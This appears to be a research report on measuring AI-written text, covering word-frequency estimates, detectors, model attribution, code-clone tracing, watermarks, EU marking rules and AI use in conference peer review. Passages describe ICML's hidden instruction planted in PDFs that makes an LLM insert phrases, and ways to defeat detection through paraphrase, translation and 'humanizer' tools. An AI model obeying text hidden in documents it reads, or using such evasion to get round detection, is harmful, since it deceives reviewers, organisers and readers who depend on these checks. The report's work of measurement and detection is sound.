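*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) uses a simpler method and shows how much the estimate depends on which words are counted. To allow for normal change, Gray took each word group's fastest yearly growth before 2023 and counted only the papers above that level of growth. For 2024, this surplus ranged from 2.4% to 12.2% of papers, depending on the group. The results are compatible because each is a minimum and rare words miss most AI-assisted papers. As a control, Gray ran the same calculation for "red", "blue" and "yellow", which models are not expected to favor, and found a surplus of 0.6%.

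*What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found a similar limitation in 1.8 million articles. Its marker words appeared 81.8% more often than their earlier trend predicted, but many words not on its list also became more common, so any fixed list captures only part of the change.

### From a lower bound to an estimate

Holzwarth and colleagues try to bring the bound closer to the true share by counting papers that contain at least one of many marker words, starting with a list of 379. An AI-assisted paper may lack the word "these", but it is unlikely to lack every word in a large set. As the set grows, m approaches 1 and the bound approaches the true share.

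However, p also approaches 1 as the set grows, because nearly every human paper will contain at least one of the words. AI can then make a visible difference in only a few papers, and small errors in p change the bound a lot. The researchers sort the words by frequency, start with the rarest, and calculate the bound for sets of increasing size. They discard any result with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points and take the highest of the rest as their estimate. The 200 rarest words alone gave a bound of 11% for abstracts in December 2025, less than half the bound from the word "these".

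A test of the procedure used simulated data, with 100,000 texts and 500 marker words per run. Each word was between 1.5 and 6 times as common in AI text as in human text. The true AI share ranged from 0 to 1, and the estimate was always within 0.02 of it.

The simulation shows that the arithmetic works when the assumptions hold. But human word use stayed constant in it, so there was no trend to extrapolate, and every AI text used the markers at the full AI rate. Real authors may ask a model to fix only two sentences, which can leave no markers. The simulation also can't show how well a line fitted to data from 2018 to 2022 predicts human writing in 2025, and Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that the extrapolation becomes more doubtful each year.

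The unit also differs from the one Liang and colleagues use. A paper counts if AI editing left markers anywhere in it, so a long paper has more chances to count than an abstract. The share of AI-assisted papers can therefore be far higher than the share of AI sentences in the same collection.

### Two detectors and a control period

The simple error correction uses one false-positive rate for a whole collection, but open Pangram's rate was over six times as high on bilingual pages as on English-only ones. Visokay and colleagues therefore sort web pages into groups by language, length, type of domain and PageRank. Their statistical model estimates the AI share of each group together with the detectors' error rates, and they weight each group by its number of pages.

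The Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and narrows each range to values that fit the data. Any remaining uncertainty about a detector's errors widens the interval around the estimated AI share.

Open Pangram scored every page, and Binoculars also scored the pages with English text. If a group's AI share is θ, the two detectors' sensitivities are S₁ and S₂, and their false-positive rates are F₁ and F₂, then:

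probability that both flag a page = θ × S₁ × S₂ + (1 − θ) × F₁ × F₂

Similar expressions cover pages that only one detector flags and pages that neither flags. The false-positive rates come mainly from 30 web archives from 2019 to 2021, which serve as the negative control, and the sensitivities come mainly from benchmarks. If some pages in those archives contained machine-generated text, the model's estimates of false positives would be too high and its estimates of later AI shares too low.

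Multiplying the rates is valid only if the detectors' errors are independent, meaning that the second detector is no more likely to misjudge a page the first got wrong than any other page. The researchers tested this on 1.77 million English pages from the control period. If the errors were independent, both detectors would have falsely flagged about 5,422 of the same pages. They falsely flagged 5,278, so the assumption holds well for human text.

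The assumption that the two detectors' verdicts are independent doesn't hold for AI text. On RAID, both detectors flagged the same 1,670 of 2,891 AI texts, when independent verdicts would have produced about 1,512 such overlaps. Texts that one detector missed were also more likely to be missed by the other. The model therefore gives two misses too much weight as evidence of human authorship, which biases its estimates downward. Visokay and colleagues expect the effect to be small but have not measured it. They left Pangram 4 out of the model because its misses overlapped even more with those of open Pangram, so adding it would have counted much of the same evidence twice.

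Binoculars also contributed little, since it barely distinguishes AI-written web pages from human ones. In the most recent archives, it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that open Pangram flagged. The web estimate thus depends mostly on open Pangram, and entirely on it for pages without English.

Overlap between test and training data also causes error because it inflates a detector's measured sensitivity. Visokay and colleagues calculate that including open Pangram's training benchmark would have made their estimates about 20% too low. In the first table in this section, raising the sensitivity from 72% to 90% similarly lowers the estimate from 8.1% to 6.4%.

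Changes in the error rates after 2021 are harder to account for. If open Pangram flags more pages each year, there may be more AI pages, or newer human pages may trigger more false flags. No negative control exists for 2026, so we can't tell which from the flags alone. Visokay and colleagues assume that each error rate shifted once after the control period and then stayed constant, which gives an estimated AI share of about 24% for August 2026. Without any shift, the estimate is 27.7%, but that model fits the data much worse.

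A pilot on part of the data allowed the false-positive rate to drift gradually from one archive to the next. The estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on the amount of drift allowed, and the data couldn't distinguish this version from the one with a single shift. The main estimate's 95% interval, 22.9% to 24.4%, therefore depends on assuming a single shift and leaves out much of the real uncertainty.

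For pages without English, even the single-shift version depends heavily on a judgment about how much sensitivity shifted after 2021. In one set of model variants, allowing a larger shift lowered the estimated AI share from 18.4% to 13.3%. The estimate for English-only pages stayed at about 33%.

### When people write like models

Methods that count words assume that people who don't use AI still write roughly as older texts or trends predict. If these people pick up "delve" from reading ChatGPT's answers, the methods will count some human writing as AI writing.

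Unscripted speech is better evidence of whether this happens than published prose, which can't show whether a person chose the word or a model supplied it. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analyzed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had labeled as spontaneous conversation. They estimated how each word's use would have changed without ChatGPT by combining other words whose use had changed in the same way before ChatGPT's release.

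In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44% more episodes than expected between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most strongly, 28 became more common. "Delve" later fell below its expected level, but "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than expected. The classifier used to remove scripted episodes was about 90% accurate, so some probably remained.

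The researchers also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had secret instructions to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. People can evidently pick up a chatbot's vocabulary, though the experiment doesn't show whether the habit lasts beyond a few minutes.

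*The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that words such as "significant" had become more common in talks at machine-learning conferences. This is weaker evidence, because a speaker may read from notes that a model edited.

Holzwarth and colleagues believe that such changes are smaller and slower than the effects of AI editing. The evidence supports this view for rare words. At their peak, the words ChatGPT favored most were typically about 50% more common in podcasts than expected, whereas Liang and colleagues found that "meticulous" was almost 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence of an ICLR 2024 review as before.

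The many-word estimate is more vulnerable because its baseline is already high. At least one of a fixed set of markers appeared in 83% of full papers in 2022 and in 95% in 2025. With the 2022 figure as the baseline, the formula gives an AI share of 71%. If human habits alone had raised the baseline to 88%, the share would be 58%.

### When marker words disappear

Other changes make the estimates too low. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" and "intricate" started to decline in arXiv abstracts in April 2024, just after researchers had publicly identified such words as signs of ChatGPT. The use of "significant", a more ordinary word that had attracted less attention, kept rising. Geng and Trotta conclude that authors were still using AI but removing words that might reveal it. Authors can also ask the model to avoid these words. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini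 to avoid four marker words while revising abstracts, it used them less often but still used them sometimes.

Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 has a much weaker preference for "delve" than earlier models did, so a list of marker words based on early versions of ChatGPT may miss text from later versions.

The two explanations may apply to different periods. Geng and Trotta argue that the drop in April 2024 came too soon for a new model to have caused it, since GPT-4o was not released until May and papers take time to write. By 2026, authors had used several newer generations of models. In either case, a drop in marker words doesn't mean that fewer people use AI.

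Gray therefore chose words whose use had kept growing after the publicity, such as "additionally" and "crucial". Words that models use less than people do may be harder still to manipulate. Geng and Trotta found that "is" and "are" have become less common in abstracts since ChatGPT's release. An author who wants to hide AI use has to do more work to restore these verbs than to replace "delve".

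## Can an output be traced to the model that produced it?

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI text in August 2026, but this figure covers all models together. Anthropic can't tell from it how many of those pages came from Claude, whether a new release added to them, or whether a particular harmful article came from Claude or a competitor's model. Splitting the total by market share would be unreliable, because one company's users may mostly ask private questions while another's run content sites. A provider that wants to assess its own model therefore needs attribution, which links an item to a particular model or provider. Attribution can rely on the style of the text, a match with a known output, or a hidden mark that the provider adds during generation.

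### Attribution by style

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, gave 799 prompts to models from eight families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. They trained a simple classifier on four kinds of features:

- layout, such as length, headings, lists and punctuation
- statistics about grammar and vocabulary
- the words and character sequences themselves
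- an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a text's content

With all four, the classifier named the right model for 81% of the answers, compared with 12.5% for guessing. With words and character sequences alone, the classifier was right for 80%. Accuracy fell to 72% after another model had paraphrased the answers, and to 56% when the researchers also removed formatting, capitals, punctuation and the opening and closing words. With only 50 words of such text, accuracy was between 22% and 27%.

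The type of task affected accuracy even more than the editing did. On prompts from a source it hadn't trained on, the classifier was right for 95% of arguments and pieces of advice, but only 36% of rewritten texts and 39% of texts that combined given sources. Rewriting someone's paragraph leaves less room for a model's own style, so style is a poor guide to which model produced an AI-edited text.

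New model versions also make attribution harder. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system called ATLAS, which starts from one open language model and trains a small add-on for each of five model families to better predict that family's writing. To attribute a text, ATLAS calculates how probable each token is with each add-on and picks the family whose add-on predicts the tokens best. It caps each token's influence so that a few odd words don't decide the result.

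ATLAS was 99.7% accurate on the model versions and kinds of text it had trained on. It was 98.0% accurate on new kinds of text, 84.3% on newer versions of the models, and 74.3% when both changed. Accuracy fell further for the classifier from *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), from 99.6% to 65.3%.

Even with 84% accuracy, ATLAS can overcount a small provider's texts. Suppose the provider's model wrote 50 of the 1,000 AI texts in a collection, and ATLAS spreads its errors evenly over the wrong families. ATLAS would correctly attribute 42 of the 50 texts to the provider, but it would also attribute 37 of the other 950 to the provider. Almost half of the 79 texts attributed to the provider would come from other providers' models. The provider could correct the total with the same arithmetic that researchers use for detectors, but only if it knew the error rates for current models.

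### Unlisted models and borrowed styles

These classifiers choose from a fixed list, so they assign a text from an unlisted model to a listed one. Desai and colleagues instead asked frontier models to name the source of a text without giving them a list. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right lab for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of texts from the other eight labs. It rarely named the exact model, and did so for only one of the 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. This method could help a provider count texts from its own models, but it can't yet isolate the effect of a new release.

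The 99.8% also leaves out texts that Fable 5.2 wrongly assigned to the big three. Fable 5.2 and two other frontier models attributed at least 89% of texts from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. The likely reason is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic has accused both companies of distilling Claude.

Ko and colleagues tested ATLAS on six distilled models whose teachers were publicly known. ATLAS identified the correct teacher for all six, attributing between 63% and 94% of each model's texts to that teacher. This is useful for identifying models that learned from Claude, but it would inflate a count of Claude's own output because texts from those models would be counted as Claude's.

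The confusion depends partly on which candidates are available. When ATLAS could choose only GPT, Claude or Gemini, it attributed 85% of texts from Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, to Claude. Fable 5.2, which could name any lab, correctly attributed 77% of that model's texts to Moonshot. Modarres and colleagues distinguished distilled models from their teachers with 75% to 99.6% accuracy for three pairs, after training on text from both. A provider can therefore reduce the confusion by adding likely imitators to its list of candidates, but it would need fresh samples whenever one of them released a new version.

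### Style in code

Models also differ in how they name variables, indent lines, write comments and structure loops. Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025), in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, had eight models write 32,000 C programs. Their classifier picked the right one of five leading models 95.4% of the time and distinguished GPT-4.1 from the closely related GPT-4o 97.6% of the time. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) reports nearly 90% accuracy among 20 models. All these programs came straight from the models, whereas code in real projects has often been edited by people and formatted automatically.

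*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) tested a classifier that identifies which of five coding agents opened a pull request (a proposed code change) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Across 33,580 pull requests, it scored 97.2% on a measure that combines missed and false attributions. However, many of its 41 features describe how an agent presents its work, such as the length of its commit messages, and that information is lost when somebody copies the code into another project.

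### Searching for a known output

Style can link a text to a model but not to a particular answer. If the provider in the bicycle example wants to know where that guide has spread, it has to search for the guide's wording. Clone analysis does this by looking for copies and near-copies of a known passage.

Comparing every stored answer with every public file would take too long, so many tools compare short numerical fingerprints. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, describe a widely used method called winnowing:

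1. Remove spaces, comments and other inessential details. The line `total = price + tax` becomes `total=price+tax`.
2. Cut the result into overlapping fragments, here of five characters: `total`, `otal=`, `tal=p` and so on. The line has 15 characters, which gives 11 fragments.
3. Turn each fragment into a number with a hash function, which always gives the same number for the same fragment. Suppose the numbers are 52, 17, 88, 41, 63, 9, 74, 30, 95, 26 and 58.
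4. Slide a window along the numbers, four at a time, and keep the smallest in each window. The first window gives 17, and the whole line gives 17, 9 and 26. These are its fingerprints.
5. Look for files with the same fingerprints, ignoring very common ones. Score each candidate by dividing the number of fingerprints it shares with the line by the number of different fingerprints in both together.

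Any two files with the same eight characters in a row share a complete window, so they keep at least one identical fingerprint. The tool can therefore discard most of the numbers and still find copies of that length, unless it ignores the shared fingerprint as too common. The same steps work on prose, usually with words instead of characters.

Gurioli and colleagues use the method in the opposite direction, to trace generated code back to the training data it may have come from. Because winnowing is slow on billions of files, they first use embeddings to pick the 100 most similar snippets and then compare fingerprints. For passages of at least 60 tokens, the combination found the source more reliably than winnowing alone.

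Researchers sort code clones into four types:

| Type | What may differ | Possible clone of `total = price + tax` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spacing, layout and comments | `total=price+tax # final amount` |
| 2 | Also names and fixed values | `amount = cost + vat` |
| 3 | Also some statements | `amount = cost + vat` followed by `print(amount)` |
| 4 | Everything except what the code does | `total = add(price, tax)` |

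A Type 1 clone of a long passage is strong evidence of copying, but a Type 4 clone is hardly any evidence. *On Code Reuse from StackOverflow* (2023) left out Type 4 clones because two programmers can solve the same problem without seeing each other's work. Researchers also disagree about how similar two fragments must be to qualify as Type 3 or Type 4, according to *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (2020).

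### What happened to ChatGPT's code

Providers' logs are private, but some developers have posted links to the ChatGPT conversations behind their work. In *Analyzing Developer Use of ChatGPT Generated Code in Open Source GitHub Projects*, Grewal, Lu and colleagues (2024) collected 9,610 code snippets from conversations that developers linked in their commits. They compared each line of a snippet with the lines the developer added to the project, and counted two lines as a match if they differed by at most two characters.

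Of the snippets, 3,044 (32%) appeared at least partly in the projects. The median matched snippet had 54% of its lines in the project, and only 319 snippets appeared in full. Developers later changed 76 of the 3,044, usually within a day. But the matched code had been in the projects for a median of only 89 days, so the study can't show how much of it lasts for years.

Das, Mondal and Roy (2024), in *Why Do Developers Engage with ChatGPT in Issue-Tracker?*, found much less reuse. They examined 360 GitHub issues (reports of bugs or requests for changes) that had both a linked ChatGPT conversation and a code change. ChatGPT's code appeared in the change for 46 issues (13%), including 21 (6% of all 360) where it was a Type 1 clone.

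Part of the difference comes from the matching rules. Das and colleagues required a match of at least 50 tokens, while Grewal and colleagues could count a few similar lines as a match. People also link conversations in issues to discuss ideas, and many of those conversations contain no code to copy. Both samples include only developers who chose to disclose their use of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, so neither rate should be applied to today's coding agents.

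Later studies have followed agents' code after it entered a project. *Will It Survive?* (2026) analyzed 648,959 lines that agents and people had added to 215 repositories (shared project folders). Developers modified agent lines at a 17% lower rate than human lines in the same repositories (hazard ratio 0.83). Earlier results conflict. *Where Is Self-admitted Code Generated by Large Language Models on GitHub?* (2024) found that developers generally made fewer changes to code labeled as GPT's, while *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love ChatGPT* (2025) found that ChatGPT-inspired lines changed sooner than others.

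Which lines a study counts can strongly affect such results. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), including third-party code that developers had copied into their projects raised the share of human lines modified from 30% to 50%. That code made up 34% of the human lines but under 4% of the agent lines, so including it would have made agent code look far more durable than human code. Results also varied by type of agent. Within 14 days, developers had modified 12.0% of the lines written by the autonomous agent Devin, 8.3% of those written by agents that people supervised, and 9.6% of those written by humans. None of these studies shows whether anyone copied the code into other projects.

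### Matches without copying

Much code is boilerplate, meaning standard lines that almost everyone writes the same way, such as those that open a file or start a web server. If a model writes ten such lines and a programmer elsewhere writes the same ten, a clone search will wrongly report a copy.

Two pieces of code can also match because they share a source. The model may have reproduced a public example from its training data, and the developer may have copied the same example directly. In other cases, the developer already had the code before using the model. About 70% of the reuse that Das and colleagues found involved ChatGPT reworking existing code, so some of the matching text may have come from the prompt.

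Requiring longer matches and ignoring common fingerprints both reduce these errors. Gurioli and colleagues ignored fingerprints that appeared in more than 0.5% of files. A provider could also run the same search on code written before its model was released, as a negative control.

A search can also miss nearly everything if it looks for the wrong outputs. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) compared repository code that a detector had flagged as AI-written with GPTCloneBench, a public collection of GPT-generated code clones. It found no matches in two repositories, and in three others the share with a match was mostly below 1%. These low match rates are weak evidence against AI use, because the developers had asked for different code from what is in GPTCloneBench. Only a log of what the model wrote for users would contain the right outputs.

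### Statistical watermarks

A provider can avoid the need for a log by marking the text with a statistical watermark, a hidden pattern in the model's choice of words. In a well-known scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, the provider uses a secret key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" tokens before each choice. The model then slightly favors green ones. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can repeat the splits and count the green tokens.

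If half of the vocabulary is green each time, about half of the tokens in human text will be green by chance. For a text with T tokens, of which G are green, the test is:

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

Suppose 140 of the 200 tokens a model writes are green. Then z is 40 / 7.07, or 5.7. Fewer than one in ten million human texts would score that high by chance. The provider can calculate this false-positive rate from the design of the watermark, whereas a detector's developers must estimate theirs from samples of human writing.

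SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed and Google uses in Gemini, selects each token through a knockout tournament. The model draws several candidate tokens, the key and the preceding tokens determine their scores, and the winner goes into the text. The detector checks whether a text's tokens have higher scores than expected by chance.

Both methods require the model to have several reasonable tokens to choose from. A quotation, a simple fact or a line of code often has only one correct continuation, which leaves little room for a mark.

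Copying and pasting preserves a watermark because it preserves the words, but a short excerpt contains less evidence. A 50-token passage from the example would have about 35 green tokens, and roughly one in 300 human-written passages of that length would have at least as many. That rate would produce too many false alarms in a search of millions of pages.

Editing weakens the pattern quickly, because replacing a token also changes the green list for the token after it. If an editor replaces a fifth of the 200 tokens at random, only 64% of the tokens will still have both their original wording and their original predecessor. The expected number of green tokens falls from 140 to about 126, which gives a z-score of 3.6. If the editor replaces half, the expected number falls to 110, and about one in eleven human texts of the same length would contain at least that many. A complete paraphrase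 or a translation replaces almost every token and usually removes the watermark.

Providers can also attach signed metadata that records where a file came from. The metadata can identify the provider with near certainty, but it is lost when somebody copies the text out of the file. Neither kind of mark helps with a model whose provider doesn't use it, or with an open model whose user switches it off.

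### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of both new and older AI systems to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format. Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt, changed the timetable. Systems that reached the market on or after August 2, 2026 have had to comply from that date, while older systems had until December 2, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

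The amendment did not delay the other transparency duties in Article 50, according to Ropes & Gray. Providers don't have to mark content from before August 2, although the European Commission recommends it where technically feasible. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice on marking in June and guidelines in July, Cobalt reports. In August, Anthropic set out how it would mark Claude's text, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

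The duty will be of limited help with attribution because the mark the Act requires must show that AI generated the content but need not identify the model. The Act also exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input, so a lot of AI-edited text can remain unmarked. In *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, Ball (2026) complains that most people who encounter marked content can't use the detectors that read the marks.

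### Which method can follow a copy?

| | Style | Clone analysis | Statistical watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Recent sample texts from every candidate model | A log of outputs, or conversations that users shared | The provider's cooperation before the model writes, and the key |
| Main false attributions | Texts from models with a similar style | Boilerplate and passages with a common source | Very few, if the text is long |
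| Main misses | Edited text and new model versions | Heavily rewritten text and outputs missing from the log | Paraphrases, translations, short excerpts and much code |
| Can it follow one output through several copies? | No | Yes, while enough of the wording remains | No, but it can show that each copy came from the model |

Suppose three sites carry versions of the bicycle guide. A style classifier or a watermark might attribute all three to the same model, but neither could show whether they came from one answer or from three separate answers to the same question. Clone analysis could show that they share long passages with one stored answer. Publication dates and shared edits might then reveal which site copied which. If the second and third sites share a typing error that the first doesn't have, one of them probably copied the other.

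A provider could also combine the methods by using a watermark to find pages with its model's text and then searching its logs only for text from those pages. This would avoid most false matches with human-written boilerplate. Outside researchers can't do this unless the provider gives them access to both the watermark key and the logs.

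## How much of peer review do models write?

Journals and scientific conferences ask several researchers to read each submitted paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, and recommend whether to accept it. Many machine-learning conferences post these reviews on the public website OpenReview. One of them, ICLR, also posts the reviews of papers it rejects, so researchers can analyze nearly all of its reviews from one year to the next. Its reviewers write their reviews in the autumn before the conference, and those for ICLR 2027 became public in November 2026.

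### Estimates from ICLR 2024 to ICLR 2027

Liang and colleagues applied their word-frequency method to reviews that four conferences received in 2023. They estimated that models had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text. Their estimate was 10.6% of sentences at ICLR 2024 and 16.9% at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Reviews for the Nature portfolio of journals showed no significant sign of ChatGPT use. The estimated share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline and in those by reviewers who reported low confidence.

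Other researchers count reviews instead of sentences. Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, ran GPTZero on all 28,028 reviews for ICLR 2024 and subtracted its average false-positive rate in earlier years. They estimated that reviewers had used AI for at least 15.8% of the reviews. Most papers have three or more reviews, so 49.4% of submissions received at least one that GPTZero flagged. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, counted reviews in which the word-frequency method attributed more than 15% of the text to a model. These made up 26.65% of reviews at ICLR 2025, the latest edition in their data.

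The best-known figure comes from Pangram Labs, which sells the detector used to produce it. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that models had fully generated 15,899 of the roughly 76,000 reviews for ICLR 2026, and that over half of the reviews involved AI in some way. As a negative control, Emi ran the same detector on reviews from 2022. It labeled none of them fully AI-generated and about one in 1,000 lightly edited, so false positives on human-written text can't explain the 21%.

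The split between generated and edited reviews is much less certain. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares a new detector with Pangram's EditLens on a random sample of reviews from ICLR 2026. EditLens labeled 24% of the reviews AI-generated and 32% AI-edited, while the new detector labeled 5% AI-generated and 61% AI-edited. The totals, 56% and 66%, are fairly close, but the AI-generated shares differ almost fivefold.

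*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) gives the first figures for ICLR 2027, using two openly available detectors, MELD and GigaCheck. Gusev set both to flag only one in 1,000 reviews from before 2023.

| ICLR edition | Reviews MELD flagged | Reviews GigaCheck flagged | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6.1% | 5.8% | Liang and colleagues: 10.6% of sentences; Russo Latona and colleagues: at least 15.8% of reviews |
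| 2025 | 17.8% | 15.9% | Sharma and colleagues: 26.65% of reviews |
| 2026 | 44.6% | 16.5% | Emi: 21% of reviews fully AI-generated |
| 2027 | 62.7% | 16.8% | |

The two detectors flag nearly the same share of reviews until 2025, when MELD's rate rises and GigaCheck's stays flat. One likely reason is that MELD is more sensitive to editing. When a model polished human reviews, MELD flagged 39.5% of the results and GigaCheck flagged 7.7%, so an increase in polishing would raise MELD's rate much more than GigaCheck's. But GigaCheck also missed about a third of 5,000 reviews that five models had written from scratch, so the number of generated reviews may still be growing even though GigaCheck's rate is flat. MELD's rates could also be too high, because its developers trained it on peer reviews from sources they don't name. If those included Gusev's older reviews, the cutoff would be too low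 for new ones.

Reviewers outside machine learning also use AI. Between 2024 and 2026, MELD flagged 31% of reviews at the PLOS journals and 29% at F1000 and its sister platforms, and GigaCheck flagged about 23% at each.

Another sign of AI use, independent of a review's wording, is how often its criticisms draw on the paper's appendix, which human reviewers often skim. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models take 62% of the weaknesses they list at least partly from the appendix. The share was 8.4% in reviews submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2024, 11.3% at ICLR 2026 and 27.6% at ICLR 2027.

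The correction formula used for detectors also works with these figures. If human reviewers still took 8.4% of weaknesses from the appendix and models took 62%, then models supplied (27.6 − 8.4) / (62 − 8.4), or about 36%, of the weaknesses in the ICLR 2027 reviews. This estimate is rough because it rests on one review for each of 200 papers with long appendices, and it assumes that reviewers used models like the four tested and copied the models' points without favoring any part of the paper. It includes points that reviewers took from a model and reworded, which a text detector would miss.

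### Three measurements at ICML 2026

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, received 24,661 papers in 2026 and offered two policies on large language models (LLMs). The no-LLM policy banned them at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. The limited-use policy let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper, suggest criticisms or draft the review.

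Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, ran a randomized trial within this system. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, they moved a random 10% (1,686) to the no-LLM policy and left 15,191 under the limited-use policy. They also randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers who accepted either policy.

The researchers then ran Pangram on samples of the reviews. It classed as human-written 52.2% of reviews for papers under the no-LLM policy and 37.0% for papers under the limited-use policy. These figures partly reflect people's choices, because many authors and reviewers had asked for a particular policy. Among reviewers assigned a policy at random, the figures were 48.2% and 35.4%. The ban therefore reduced AI involvement, but only from about 65% of reviews to 52%.

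In July 2026, the researchers also ran an anonymous survey, which 1,311 reviewers completed, about 7% of all reviewers. Of those under the no-LLM policy, 22.5% reported using an LLM. Under the limited-use policy, 91.5% reported using one, and 36.5% reported at least one use that the policy prohibited, including brainstorming feedback or questions with a model (24.2%) and having it draft an outline or parts of the review (16.2%). Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or borderline use often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what the rules allowed.

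*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers tried to detect LLM-written reviews. For each paper, they randomly picked two phrases from a list of 170,000 and added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, that told any LLM to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer uploaded the file to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the review form, the phrases usually appeared in the review.

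The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs. ICML deleted these reviews. ICML requires authors to supply a reviewer for their submission, and it also rejected 497 papers because the person they supplied had broken the rule. Kim and colleagues attribute these rejections to 398 of the reviewers, so some must have been supplied for more than one paper.

### Why the ICML numbers differ

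| What the share counts | No-LLM policy | Limited-use policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that Pangram did not class as human-written, by the paper's policy | 47.8% | 63.0% |
| The same, among randomized reviewers | 51.8% | 64.6% |
| Surveyed reviewers who reported any LLM use | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Surveyed reviewers who reported a prohibited use | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Reviews with both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |

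The hidden phrases provide the strongest evidence against an individual reviewer. According to Kim and colleagues, the chance of even one false match among the roughly 53,000 reviews under the no-LLM policy was about one in 10,000. But 1.5% is far too low as an estimate of prevalence. Reviewers escaped detection if they rewrote the model's answer, pasted in only their own draft for polishing, or noticed the instruction. People knew about the method for most of the review period, and models sometimes failed to follow the instruction. Limited-use reviewers whose text contained the phrases faced no penalty.

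Pangram can catch reviewers who avoided the trap, but it can't detect LLM use that leaves no trace in the text. If a reviewer asks a chatbot to explain a proof and then writes the review alone, Pangram should label the review as human-written. Under the limited-use policy, that reviewer would still report LLM use in the survey, which helps explain why the survey figure of 91.5% is so much higher than Pangram's 63.0%.

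Under the no-LLM policy, by contrast, Pangram found AI involvement in about half of the reviews, but fewer than a quarter of the surveyed reviewers admitted to any use. Underreporting probably explains much of the gap. The survey was voluntary and excluded everyone the trap had caught, and people who broke a rule may be reluctant to say so even anonymously. Some reviewers may also have used grammar checkers that run on language models, which the policy tolerated. Award-winning reviewers were overrepresented in the survey, but reweighting for this raised the share who admitted use to only 23.3%.

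The survey is therefore most useful for learning how reviewers use models, and Pangram's figures are most useful for comparing groups. The difference between the randomized groups is more trustworthy than the estimate for either group, because the same detector errors affect both.

### Polished reviews and sanctions

Many conferences let reviewers polish their text with a model but forbid them from generating a review. Enforcing this rule requires a detector that can distinguish polished reviews from generated ones. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors can do this, using 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier and more than 46,000 versions that models had polished, expanded or written from scratch. The results below are for the harder part of the test, which used newer models and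 more varied prompts.

| How the review came about | Pangram labeled it "AI" | GPTZero labeled it "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it without help | 0% | 1.0% |
| A person wrote it and a model polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| A model expanded a person's key points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| A model wrote it from the paper and basic instructions | 97.0% | 96.0% |

A 3% error rate is too high for automatic punishment. NeurIPS 2025 had over 75,000 reviews, so if every reviewer had polished their text with a model, within the rules, a detector with that error rate would have wrongly flagged about 2,250 reviews. The risk also depends on which model a reviewer uses. Pangram labeled 0.5% of reviews polished with GPT-5 as AI, and 5.3% of those polished with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some worried reviewers might run their text through a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites text to evade detectors. This made false flags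 much more common with GPTZero, which then labeled 65.6% of the polished reviews as AI.

A complete ban avoids this problem, because a detector only has to separate unaided writing from everything else. Pangram made no mistakes on the unaided reviews, although some of them may have been in its training data. But it labeled 74.7% of the polished reviews as human, so it would miss most people who broke the ban by polishing their reviews.

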